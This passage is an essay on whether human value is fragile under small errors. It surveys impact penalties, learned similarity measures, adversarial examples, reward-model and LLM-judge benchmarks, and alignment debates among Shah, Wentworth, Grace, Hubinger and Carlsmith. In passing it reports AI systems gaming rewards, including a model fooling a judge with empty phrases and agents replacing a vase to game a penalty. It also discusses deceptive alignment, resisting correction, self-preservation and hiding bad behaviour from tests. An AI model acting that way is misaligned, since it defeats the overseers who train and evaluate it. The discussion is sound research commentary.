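Armstrong and Levinstein's measure compares the probabilities of outcomes rather than the outcomes that actually occur. Suppose an AI serves a fickle voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this happens to decide a very close election. They would not count that as high impact, because many other small things could have changed the result.

The penalty leaves out any difference that doesn't change a fact on the list. The death on the ship, for example, would probably not affect the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Io. Armstrong and Levinstein aim to detect an AI seizing great power, not every loss of value, and they assume it couldn't do so without changing some of the billions of listed facts. They admit that an AI already in control of the world might set all those facts however it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before it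 gains control. The penalty also applies to good changes, so an AI that could cure cancer might do nothing unless its designers made an exception.

Another of their proposals brings value back in. It takes a large set of value functions, meant to include everything humans may really care about, and penalises the AI if its being turned on makes much difference to the expected score on any of them. Applied to two finished outcomes, the same idea gives

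$$d_{\mathcal U}(w,w')=\max_{v\in\mathcal U}|v(w)-v(w')|.$$

If the true value function is in the set $\mathcal U$, no outcome within $\delta$ can be worse than the original by more than $\delta$. This is the first trivial measure again, but more useful, because the designer doesn't need to know which value function in the set is the true one. However, a bigger set assigns large distances to more harmless changes. For example, if we add the surveyor's values to the passengers', the shift becomes a large change.

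Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an agent can still do after it acts. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, where 0 means it can't get there. If $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the baseline, a simple measure of damage is $1-R(s;s')$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But if the agent breaks a vase it can't mend, this measure reaches its maximum of 1, so breaking another ninety-nine vases doesn't increase it.

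*Relative reachability* is the average loss of access to all possible states, where $|S|$ is the number of states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\bigr).$$

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a small grid world where an agent has to push a box out of its way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the box can still be moved back, but the agent ends up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the original state exactly. Agents penalised by the simple measure took the short route, while those penalised by relative reachability took the longer one.

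Relative reachability still gives too little weight to repeated damage. Suppose states differ only in which of a hundred vases are intact, and the agent can break any vase but mend none. Breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking $k$ vases gives a distance of $1-2^{-k}$, which is already 0.999 for ten. The measure does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but the last ninety add less than 0.001 to the distance.

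It also leaves out any state that the agent gains access to, including dangerous ones. If the agent can reverse a change, and the time this takes doesn't count, the distance is zero, so an injury that heals completely doesn't affect the final comparison. Krakovna and colleagues note that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. These would serve the same purpose as the passenger's weights on the ship.

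A small distance from the baseline isn't always good, either. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Among agents penalised for any departure from what would have happened without them, some took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

### Letting the scenario choose the measure

Wentworth suggested asking under which distance measures value is fragile, and then which measure matters in each scenario. If one AI takes control of the world, the relevant measure probably comes from the AI's own concepts, so two outcomes are close if the AI treats them as similar. If many AI-run firms compete, the relevant measure might depend on economic results, so two futures with the same profits would be close.

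The profit measure gives an easy example of fragility. Firms in one future make their profits by selling people food, houses and holidays, while firms in another make the same profits by selling machinery to one another after the people have gone. The two futures are close in profit, which is what matters to the firms, but very different in value. Wages, prices or the number of human customers would distinguish them, but the measure would include those things only if competition depended on them.

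This proposal avoids both trivial answers, as long as whoever describes the scenario chooses the measure before checking what it implies about value. But Turner's doubt about leaving out the dynamics still applies. He took Wentworth to be asking which compact ways of *generating* perturbations would damage value, and a way of generating perturbations is part of how a scenario unfolds. Wentworth replied that once we have a set of perturbations, or a distance measure on them, we can ask whether value survives them without knowing where they came from.

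That is true once we have chosen the measure, but choosing it already requires a forecast of the dynamics. To know that profit is the right measure, we have to know that firms compete, that profits determine which of them survive, and that no government or customer will step in. Similarly, an AI's concepts matter only if the AI has enough power to act on them.

We may also need more from the forecast than a distance measure. If an AI can't tell two outcomes apart, its concepts give it no reason to prefer the good one to the bad one, but chance or physical constraints might still favour one of them. If it can tell them apart, even slightly, and it maximises hard, it will always choose the one that scores higher on its proxy, and we can't work out which one that is from how close the outcomes are.

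## Similarity measures for particular domains, and whether machines can learn them

Perhaps a machine could learn the human measure of similarity from examples, even if nobody can write it down. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, suggested this to Wentworth in a 2019 discussion of Grace's essay. He argued that simple rules for similarity would also fail in vision and speech recognition, yet machine learning works well for both. A comment on *Distance Functions are Hard*, a post about the same problem, points out that face-recognition systems already use a learned distance between pictures of faces. On this view, distance measures are brittle only when people write them by hand.

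Wentworth replied that a network might be excellent at predicting the hidden pixels in an image and still treat two scenes as nearly the same when people would find them very different. If an AI made that mistake about values, it could rate two outcomes almost equally even though they were disastrously different for people. He also asked how anyone could tell whether a learned similarity measure was right without a written one to check it against.

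Shah and Wentworth also agreed in part. Shah granted that networks trained on the image collections of the time learned features that predict the right label but aren't the ones people care about. He expected networks to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree, from richer data that included touch, sound and the chance to act and see what happens. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the same for values.

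Shah and Wentworth's remaining disagreement was partly about what kind of answer they needed. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something he could verify, as an engineer designing the world's largest bridge wants simulations as well as evidence that smaller bridges stayed up. Another participant objected that what matters is whether the bridge stands, not whether anybody verified it. That is true, but somebody has to decide whether to open the bridge before knowing whether it will stand.

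In his newsletter, Rohin Shah guessed that AI systems will increasingly use human concepts as they improve, and that a system ten times as intelligent as us would probably still use them. Beyond that level, he expected systems to find better concepts that are alien to us. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses the related idea that the useful ways of summarising the world are few enough for an advanced AI to have a good chance of finding ours.

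### When a small change turns a 3 into a 5

Images are the best place to test these claims, because people can look at two pictures and say whether they show the same thing. The simplest distances compare pictures pixel by pixel. If $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, we can count the pixels that differ, take the largest change to any one pixel, or calculate

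$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how badly the last formula can measure similarity. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the picture a distance of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the original, the goldfinch looked the same as before. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, a distance of 19 is equivalent to changing each value by only about 5% of the brightness range.

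An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the familiar kind, the change to a picture is too small for people to notice, but the model gives the two versions different answers. Engineers have responded by training networks to give the same answer for every picture within a fixed pixel distance of the original.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which a small change alters what people see but the model's answer stays the same. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. For each digit, their program searched for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. In one version, it then copied across only some of the differing pixels. Changing 20 of the 784 pixels in one 3 turned it into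 a 5.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Permitted change | Made by | Alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 on average when successful) | program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
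| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The networks with extra robustness did worse on these pictures than an ordinary one. When a change to a few pixels had led people to see a different digit, the ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time, and the robust networks between 27% and 58%. One network came with a mathematical proof that it would keep giving the original, correct label for at least 87% of the test digits, however their pixels were changed within a limit of 0.4. On the digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but keeping the original label is the wrong goal when a change within the limit can turn a 3 into another digit.

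This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle Wentworth's worry with a guarantee, because a guarantee about small changes is only as good as the distance measure that defines "small".

Tramèr and colleagues also explain how a network can make this mistake and still score well on ordinary tests. The number of bright pixels in a picture has little to do with whether it shows an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and modest changes to each pixel don't affect the count. A network can therefore rely on a feature that is predictive and stable but isn't the human concept, much as Shah had said. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to people's answers, but the networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

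Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance *aligned* with people's labels is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people. A distance is aligned if every picture is closer to all the pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. With such a distance and one labeled example of each digit, a classifier could label every new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example.

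The converse is even easier to show. Given a perfect classifier, we can set the distance between two pictures to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. This resembles the trivial measure that defines distance as difference in value. If we want a measure on which no good outcome is close to a bad one, we must already be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones. But the result concerns perfect agreement, and a learned measure could be useful without being perfect.

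### Fitting a distance to people's comparisons

A common way to learn a distance is to start with a network that someone has trained for another purpose. Inside it, each picture becomes a list of numbers, its *representation*, which records features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small picture and two distorted copies and asked which copy was more like the original. They then gave the features weights that made the distance agree with the answers. In simplified form, if $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the values of feature $k$ in two pictures, the distance is

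$$d(a,b)=\sum_k w_k(a_k-b_k)^2,\qquad w_k\ge 0.$$

Suppose the first copy differs from the original by 3 in one feature, and the second copy differs by 2 in another. With both weights set to 1, the distances are 9 and 4, so the second copy is closer. If people say the first copy looks closer, the fitting procedure can raise the weight of the second feature to 4. The distances are then 9 and 16, and the measure matches people's judgment.

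Those comparisons concern blur, noise and similar distortions. Judging that a lizard is more like a fish than a leaf takes knowledge of what the pictures show. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested such judgments with triplets, sets of three pictures from which a person or a network picks the odd one out. Guessing is right a third of the time.

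They first adjusted one large vision network, the "teacher", to imitate a collection of human choices. It correctly predicted 61.7% of the choices it hadn't been trained on. The best possible score was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to label many new triplets of photographs and retrained other networks on those labels, so they didn't have to ask people about every triplet.

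To test the results, they collected new human judgements of triplets at three levels: comparisons between broadly different things, fine distinctions within one category, and the boundaries between categories.

| Type of triplet | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
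| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The worst network in the top row did barely better than guessing, even though it was a trained image classifier and classifiers did well on category boundaries. A network can learn to tell a dog from a wolf without representing that both are more like a fish than like a sofa. One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background, but placed them closer to other animals after retraining. Two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks did before retraining.

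The retrained networks could score higher than the rate at which people agreed because the majority's choice counted as correct, and individuals often depart from the majority. The networks also became unsure about the same triplets as people. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Retraining also improved the networks' results in 32 of 40 tests of learning new categories from one example each, and raised their accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

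These results partly support both sides of the 2019 dispute. As Shah argued, networks can learn a measure of similarity close to the human one, at least for photographs of ordinary things. But they can also become very good at their task without learning it, as Wentworth argued, and in this case human comparisons were needed to correct them. Muttenthaler and colleagues could check a network's measure without a formula for the human one, by collecting fresh judgements and counting how often the network agreed. This check only shows how often the measure is right about pictures like those in the test. Wentworth wanted more than that, because a hard optimiser may search far outside the sample.

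Looking inside a network is a less reliable check. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. They worked out which properties of the objects best predicted each set of choices, and found 68 such dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, grouping pictures that people labelled as food, technology or round things.

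But most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, while more of the network's dimensions concerned how things look. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. When Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions directly, the network's only approximated the human ones. Someone who looked only at the top pictures for "food" might have concluded that the network shared the concept.

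Different parts of a network also give different measures of similarity, so we have to test which one is closest to human judgement. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people's judgements best in their last layer, while some newer networks, trained on pictures with captions, matched best in their middle layers. *MAME*, a study of which changes to a picture people can notice, finds that networks match people well on high-level features and less well on low-level ones.

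### From pictures to values

Values may be harder for machines to learn than image categories, because people argue about values more than about whether a picture shows a lizard. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models probably have similar gaps, because their training also rewards them mainly for telling close alternatives apart.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether a human-like sense of similarity helps a machine learn what people value. They collected people's value judgements about short descriptions of actions, and had people and several language models judge how similar the actions were. Simple learning programs then chose actions one at a time and received rewards based on the value judgements. Programs whose similarity judgements were more like people's chose fewer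 harmful actions while learning, and generalised better to actions they hadn't tried. The pattern held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

This would work because a program that treats lying to a friend as similar to lying to a colleague can learn to avoid both from one bad outcome. A program that groups actions by the words in their descriptions might instead predict that "lying to a friend" is as good as "writing to a friend". But the result doesn't show that a program can learn similarity first and values afterwards, because people's sense of how alike two actions are may already reflect how wrong they think the actions are.

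*Reward models* are the most direct use of a learned measure of human judgement. These networks score a language model's answers as people would, and developers use the scores to train the language model. A good reward model should detect a small error that spoils an answer and be unaffected by a rewording that doesn't. Schröder and colleagues' shame-and-shave pairs test the first ability in language models.

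*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models can detect subtle errors and ignore style. It paired correct answers with answers containing a subtle error, each written in a short plain style, a longer style, and a longer style with headings and lists. In the hardest comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more impressive style, even the best reward models chose the right answer only 46.6% of the time. This is below the 50% expected by chance, which means that style was outweighing correctness. Averaged over all the combinations of style, the best score was about 70%.

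Later reward models are much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average of 96% for its best model. It attributes the gain mainly to a very large and carefully selected set of comparisons, which supports Shah's expectation that more and better data would help. A high score on a published test shows that a model has overcome the biases tested, but the improvement may not extend to other biases.

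*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the form of answers but not their quality, for example by paraphrasing or reformatting them. Reward models that had ranked the original answers well often ranked the altered ones much less accurately, sometimes worse than chance. Training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase roughly halved this loss of accuracy on one difficult group of questions. Language models trained on that reward model's scores also produced better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons with models trained on a standard reward model's scores.

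Training a model to ignore rewording calls for the same caution as the robust digit networks, because it works only if the rewording leaves the meaning unchanged. If one paraphrase in a hundred drops a "not", the training also teaches the model to ignore that change.

These tests assume that people know which answer is right. Wei Dai, who also took part in the 2019 discussion, doubted that this holds for values. He worried mainly that people don't know what their real values are, especially in unfamiliar future situations, and less that values are complex or fragile. If designers don't know their own values, they can't specify them for an AI, and the AI can't learn them by watching the designers.

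In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has studied correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. It could not work out from the pictures whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone who still breathes but has lost much of her brain. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations we now argue about did not affect the labels.

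More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. Another participant in the 2019 discussion raised a similar problem about population ethics, where people disagree about whether creating additional happy lives is good. An AI that learned from human behaviour would need some rule for deciding such a question, and many people might regard either answer as catastrophic.

One reply to Dai is to have an AI learn how people would want to work out their values, instead of learning the values themselves. Dai didn't think people already had such preferences in a form that an AI could simply learn, and he thought that finding out which kinds of deliberation are good enough would be a very hard project in philosophy and social science. Shah preferred AI systems that try to help, as a personal assistant can help somebody without knowing all their values. Wentworth thought this didn't solve the problem,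 because we would still need to define what it means for someone to want something, and he doubted that "wanting" is the same sort of concept as "tree".

Dai's worry also limits what we can learn from the triplet experiments. Muttenthaler and colleagues could score a network against the majority answer because there usually was one. Where people haven't made up their minds, a measure fitted to their answers will reflect whatever they happened to say first.

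### The input that scores highest

One participant in the 2019 discussion thought that adversarial examples were the wrong test. They show that bad cases exist, but somebody has to search for those cases, whereas an AI that optimises the world for its idea of the good searches for the outcome that scores highest. The participant proposed finding the picture that an image classifier scores as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat to us. If it does, they suggested, then by analogy an AI's perfect utopia might also be pretty good.

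The same participant had found discouraging evidence in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert looked for pictures that would strongly activate chosen parts of a network. When they only adjusted the pixels to raise the activation, they got noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network responded to strongly. They got recognisable pictures of eyes, fur or buildings only after they added constraints, such as requiring the activation to stay high when the picture was shifted or rotated slightly.

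Mahner and colleagues ran a newer version of the test in 2025. They used an image generator trained to produce realistic pictures, and searched its pictures for those that scored highest on one of VGG-16's dimensions. These pictures appeared to match the labels that people had given the dimension. This is a better result than noise, but much of the improvement came from the generator, which limited the search to natural-looking pictures. In the regret formula's terms, it restricted $R$, the set of outcomes that the search could reach. The test therefore shows that this network's scores are a fair guide among realistic pictures, but not what an unrestricted search would find.

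Some networks do better without such help. *MAME* mentions studies of robust networks, which are trained to withstand small changes to pixels. In these studies, altering a picture to change the network's high-level features also changed what people saw in it. A search that starts from a picture of a dog and pushes a robust network towards "cat" may therefore produce a picture that people would also find more cat-like. But the same kinds of network missed the change from 3 to 5, so training them to withstand small pixel changes seems to improve the features they use while making them miss some changes that matter.

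The test is harder to run on evaluators of text, because nobody can search all possible answers. But training a language model against an evaluator is a way of searching for answers that score highly, and it can find very poor ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that decide whether an answer matches a reference solution. During one training run, the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge accepted as correct. The researchers then found that judges would often also accept a single colon, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

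No person would mistake a colon for the solution to a mathematics problem, so these judges fail the test. Zhao and colleagues added such empty answers to a judge's training data, marked as wrong, and the judge then rejected nearly all of them. This fixed the failures they knew about, but a further search might find others. In 2019, Shah thought things were reasonably likely to go badly if designers froze a learned measure and then made the agent that relied on it more and more capable, but he expected the measure to keep learning too. Whether continued learning is enough depends on whether people notice the failures in time to correct them.

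Passing the test wouldn't be enough for the analogy with utopia, either. *Magical Categories* responds to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to teach machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and then build more intelligent machines that would value what the first ones had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because its training examples wouldn't determine whether those count as smiles. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine wouldn't make such a crude mistake.

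Suppose Hibbard was right, and the machine's concept of a smile matched ours exactly. Its highest-scoring picture would then show a human face with a lovely smile, and would pass the test. Yudkowsky pointed out that a powerful enough machine could still produce smiles by wiring people's faces into position. The test would miss this because it would compare only pictures of faces, which don't show how the smiles were produced.

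## Which changes to test: random, omitted, learned and worst-case

Even a good measure of distance isn't enough to determine whether value is fragile, because two changes of the same size can have very different effects. In the ship's log, an edit of distance 1 could record a passenger's death or misspell "biscuit". To say how much value a change of that size destroys, we also need a perturbation distribution, which gives the probability of each possible change.

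People who argue about fragility have had at least four kinds of change in mind:

- *Random changes* come about by chance, with every change of a given size equally likely.
- *Omissions* remove one whole feature and leave everything else alone, as in the future without consciousness.
- *Learned errors* are the mistakes a system tends to make when it picks up values from examples, ratings or text.
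- The *worst-case change* is whichever change does the most damage within a given distance.

Let $P$ be a distribution over outcomes near a good outcome $w$, and let $\tau$ be a value so low that we would call an outcome almost worthless. The expected loss and the chance of ruin are

$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\,[u(w)-u(w')],\qquad \Pr_{w'\sim P}\,[u(w')\le\tau].$$

The worst case doesn't need any probabilities. It replaces the average with a maximum, as the formula for outcome sensitivity did.

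### A thousand features, ten of them essential

Suppose an outcome has 1,000 features. Ten are essential, and changing any one of them makes the outcome worthless. Changing any of the other 990 lowers its value by about a thousandth. If we measure distance by the number of features changed, ten of the 1,000 possible changes at a distance of 1 make the outcome worthless.

If $k$ different features change at random, the chance that at least one of them is essential is

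$$1-\binom{990}{k}\Big/\binom{1000}{k}.$$

| Change | Chance of ruin | Is value fragile? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at random | 1% | almost always not |
| Ten features at random | about 10% | usually not |
| 100 features at random | about 65% | probably |
| One feature, the worst available | 100% | certainly |

The value function is the same in every row, and only the choice of change alters the verdict.

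The table leaves out omissions because their effect depends on what people tend to forget. Suppose someone writing down her values forgets one feature. If she is ten times as likely to forget any given essential feature as any inessential one, the chance of ruin is about 9%. If she is a tenth as likely, it is 0.1%. Either could be true, because the most important things come to mind easily, but some are so universal that nobody thinks to mention them. For example, someone who asks for her mother to be taken out of a burning building may not add that her mother should be alive.

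For learned errors, suppose 50 of the features never vary in the examples a system learns from, and it gets exactly those 50 wrong. If the essential features are scattered at random among the thousand, the chance that the system gets at least one of them wrong is about 40%. The chance is zero if all ten vary in the examples, and ruin is certain if even one of them never varies. Consciousness may be an essential feature that never varies, which is worrying, since examples of human life nearly always involve conscious people. A system could still learn about its importance from what people have written about it.

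These figures depend on the assumptions that each feature is either right or wrong and that nothing can make up for a missing essential one. Every feature also counts as an equally big change, so the percentages would differ if we divided consciousness into fifty features. The number ten is invented. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one feature is essential, and nobody has counted them. If no feature were essential, the worst single change would remove 0.1% of the value, and even 100 changes would remove only about 10%.

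The example also concerns finished outcomes, and one random change to an agent's value function needn't lead to one random change in the outcome. Turner pointed out that making a world decent by human standards takes resources that most other purposes could use too. An agent whose values omit one essential feature has no particular wish to remove it, but if the agent optimises hard, it would give up the feature wherever keeping it took any resources. The feature would survive if something the agent wanted also produced it, with no extra resources needed.

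### Fifty wrong bytes

Yudkowsky makes the clearest claim that random changes are ruinous when he says that value falls off rapidly as a 1,000-byte specification of happiness mutates. Carlsmith quotes this remark as a sign that Yudkowsky sometimes treats value as fragile under many kinds of slight difference, though the only example in Yudkowsky's encyclopaedia entry is an omission.

How quickly value falls depends on how many of the bytes are essential. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 change at random, leaving 950 correct, as in Yudkowsky's example. All the essential bytes survive about 60% of the time if there are ten of them, but less than once in 200 attempts if there are a hundred.

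The shortest possible specification probably has many essential bytes, because compression removes the repetition that would help a reader recover from an error. One wrong byte can make much of a compressed file unreadable, whereas one misspelling in an ordinary essay rarely matters. Yudkowsky's entry is about how short a description of value could be, so a steep fall is plausible for the text he had in mind. But the steepness may come from the compression and be weak evidence about happiness. A longer specification of the same happiness that repeated every clause three times in different words could survive many more random changes.

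If the specification is a computer program, a random change will often stop it from running, leaving the AI with no goal rather than slightly wrong values. That would also be a failure, but a very different one from filling the universe with the wrong kind of happiness.

Among real errors, memory faults that flip bits in a computer most resemble random mutation. Mistakes about values usually have causes that make some of them much more likely than others. People forget what they take for granted, programmers reverse a sign, and raters prefer answers that sound confident. A trained network also doesn't contain a 1,000-byte text of its values. Whatever values it has depend on a vast quantity of numbers, which engineers often round off to save memory without changing the network's behaviour much. The byte example is a good warning that 95% of a text needn't give 95% of the value, but it is weak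 evidence about the mistakes that AI developers are likely to make.

Differences between people's values are more realistic changes to test. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who all want to fill the universe with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of the best kind. If a small change in the kind of pleasure destroyed most of its value, each of them would find the others' universes nearly worthless. He also notes that some of his friends don't object to endlessly repeating the best experience or to living in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky presented as ways to lose nearly everything.

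Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about futures built to other people's values, and he suggests that comparing humans' values may show where claims of fragility are too hasty. But he adds that people's similar bodies, brains and upbringing don't by themselves show that their values would stay close under extreme optimisation. For example, classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who care only about reducing suffering) are alike in many ways, but under such optimisation the first group wants a universe full of bliss, while the second might prefer an empty one.

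### Forgetting the nostrils

In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), Grace objected that the usual illustrations test only one kind of error, in which somebody tries to define value as a philosopher defines a concept and forgets to include boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to say that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also has an imperfect model of a face, but it makes different mistakes, and most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. She guessed that learned values would likewise be somewhat wrong, but much less likely to destroy all the value in the universe than values somebody had tried to write down.

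Grace suggested using machine learning to find out what human flourishing looks like in many different scenarios. She also thought that written definitions could be much better than the usual examples imply, since a typical example comes from a writer who spends an hour imagining how a more ignorant person might go wrong. If a hundred people instead spent a hundred years on a very detailed description, she could imagine the result being pretty close to human values, though she had no good sense of how far off it would be. She accepted that neither method would capture those values exactly.

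Her doubt was about the step from "not exactly right" to "worthless". She thought it rested on a few examples in which the written values entirely exclude something, and on the assumption that an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever. (If people could correct it over time, she thought the speed of correction would matter too.)

Grace was right about Yudkowsky's best-known examples, but he had also discussed a learned error. In his reply to Hibbard, he described a machine that learns from examples rather than a written definition and still might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

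One reader of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the comparison with faces. The reader argued that the part of an AI that models human morality might work well, but other parts could misinterpret it. The reader also expected any maximiser to find and exploit bugs in its model of morality.

A later discussion returned to the comparison, using a face without a nose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would pay attention when the image that a network rated as most face-like looked human. Someone replied that modern image generators don't have this problem. But generators normally produce pictures like those they were trained on, whereas Soares was asking about the highest-scoring picture. Carlsmith has observed that if you ask ChatGPT for the most cat-like picture possible, you get an ordinary cat, though he accepts that a thorough search of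 the network might still find something strange. Normal-looking faces from a generator are therefore evidence that learned errors are usually mild, but not that they stay mild when an agent searches hard for the highest score.

Learning values also differs from learning facts. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions. Nothing similar corrects a wrong value that leads to the right behaviour in every training case. The blogger Scott Alexander compared moral theories to railway lines that share a route through the middle of a city and then go to opposite ends of the map. Most theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, so a system trained on ordinary cases could learn any of them. Its errors would be small where the theories agree, but training would do little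 to limit them where the theories disagree.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion agreed with Grace that machine learning would probably describe human flourishing better than people could. But they had once tried to design an AI that would fulfil human requests, and found that "fulfil", "human" and "request" each took a very long time to define. A learning system might also change the people it learned from, perhaps by pressing them to adopt simpler values that were easier to learn. A test comparing its values with theirs would then show no error, even if people had lost much of what they used to care about.

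### When a learned error need not be small

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, thought Grace's argument mostly worked for one kind of learned error and failed for another. Developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on some objective, but the system may learn to pursue a different goal. In *proxy alignment*, it pursues something that usually goes along with the objective. Training then keeps the goal roughly in line with the objective, because a system whose goal strays too far scores badly.

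In *deceptive alignment*, the system understands the objective but pursues it only as a means to something else, for example because it expects the developers to modify the system if it scores badly. It would score well whether its real goal was close to human values or unrelated to them. Training therefore no longer moves the real goal closer to the intended one, and Hubinger saw no reason to expect the real goal to be only slightly wrong. In the 1,000-feature example, such a system might have 900 features wrong rather than 50.

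Hubinger added that a deceptive system might be able to influence its own training and so resist correction. A system that wasn't deceptive in training could also become deceptive later, particularly if a rival AI chose its outputs to encourage this.

If he is right, learned errors can be large, but this doesn't show that small errors are disastrous. A system that secretly wants paperclips is nowhere near human values, so it doesn't test what happens close to them. In the same discussion, Shah said a system might learn to seek influence because that goal fitted the behaviour it had observed. He called this a real worry, but only tangentially related to fragility. Hubinger's reply still weakens Grace's case for optimism, because she expected learned values to be fairly close to the right ones.

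### What trained systems get wrong

Some errors in trained systems are systematic rather than random. The reward models that preferred a wrong answer in an impressive style to a plain correct one, and the judges that accepted a single colon as a solution, had learned to respond to something that often accompanies a good answer. The same mistake could then affect thousands of different questions, and a model in training could learn to exploit it.

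Learned errors can also occur together. In experiments on *emergent misalignment*, researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Carlsmith suggests that such a model in effect works out what kind of character would write bad code, and then acts like that character. If one mistake in training changes 100 features together, and those features are otherwise a random selection, the chance of ruin in our example is 65% rather than 1%. To predict the damage, we therefore need to know which errors tend to occur together as well as how large each one is.

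The bundle in these experiments is recognisably human, which gives some support to Grace. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have ideas of goodness and badness that training can build on. Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes even though the animals had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. But he also describes a model whose reasoning repeatedly broke into near-nonsense about parted illusions while it was deciding whether to cheat on a task. He thinks it is reasonable to see something alien in this, though he finds it unclear what follows.

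In December 2025, Carlsmith said he had not yet seen a model reason that it should take over because its favourite world would be worthless to humans. The scheming he knew of was mostly connected with cheating for reward, or with a model placing some value on its own survival. He counted this as evidence against the gloomier predictions, and said he would change his mind if models began to reason that way. The evidence is weaker if a model with such aims would hide them, and Hubinger's deceptive system would have a reason to.

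Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) accepts that even minor flaws can be a serious problem in a system that pursues long-term goals and optimises for them extremely hard. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems like that. For other systems, he thinks strange behaviour in some situations would lead to disaster only if those situations mattered and the behaviour was of a catastrophic kind, such as seizing power. For example, an image classifier that mistakes a carefully altered gorilla for a school bus may still be good at sorting holiday photographs.

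Carlsmith would like to see the same question asked about *corrigibility*, which includes a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He doesn't think anyone has yet made the case that a small error in this willingness would destroy it, as Yudkowsky did for value. Suppose two systems both refuse to resist shutdown, but the second defines "resisting" slightly differently. Whether the difference is dangerous depends on which cases the two definitions classify differently, and on whether the second system seeks out those cases.

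Researchers can study much of this by training a system in one set of situations and watching what it does in another. If the new situations are a fair sample of those it will meet in use, researchers can estimate how often its learned errors will do harm. But if the system can recognise a test and save its bad behaviour for later, its behaviour in the test is no longer a fair sample, and testers have to plan for the worst thing it could do.

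## When two nearly equal value functions lead to equally good outcomes

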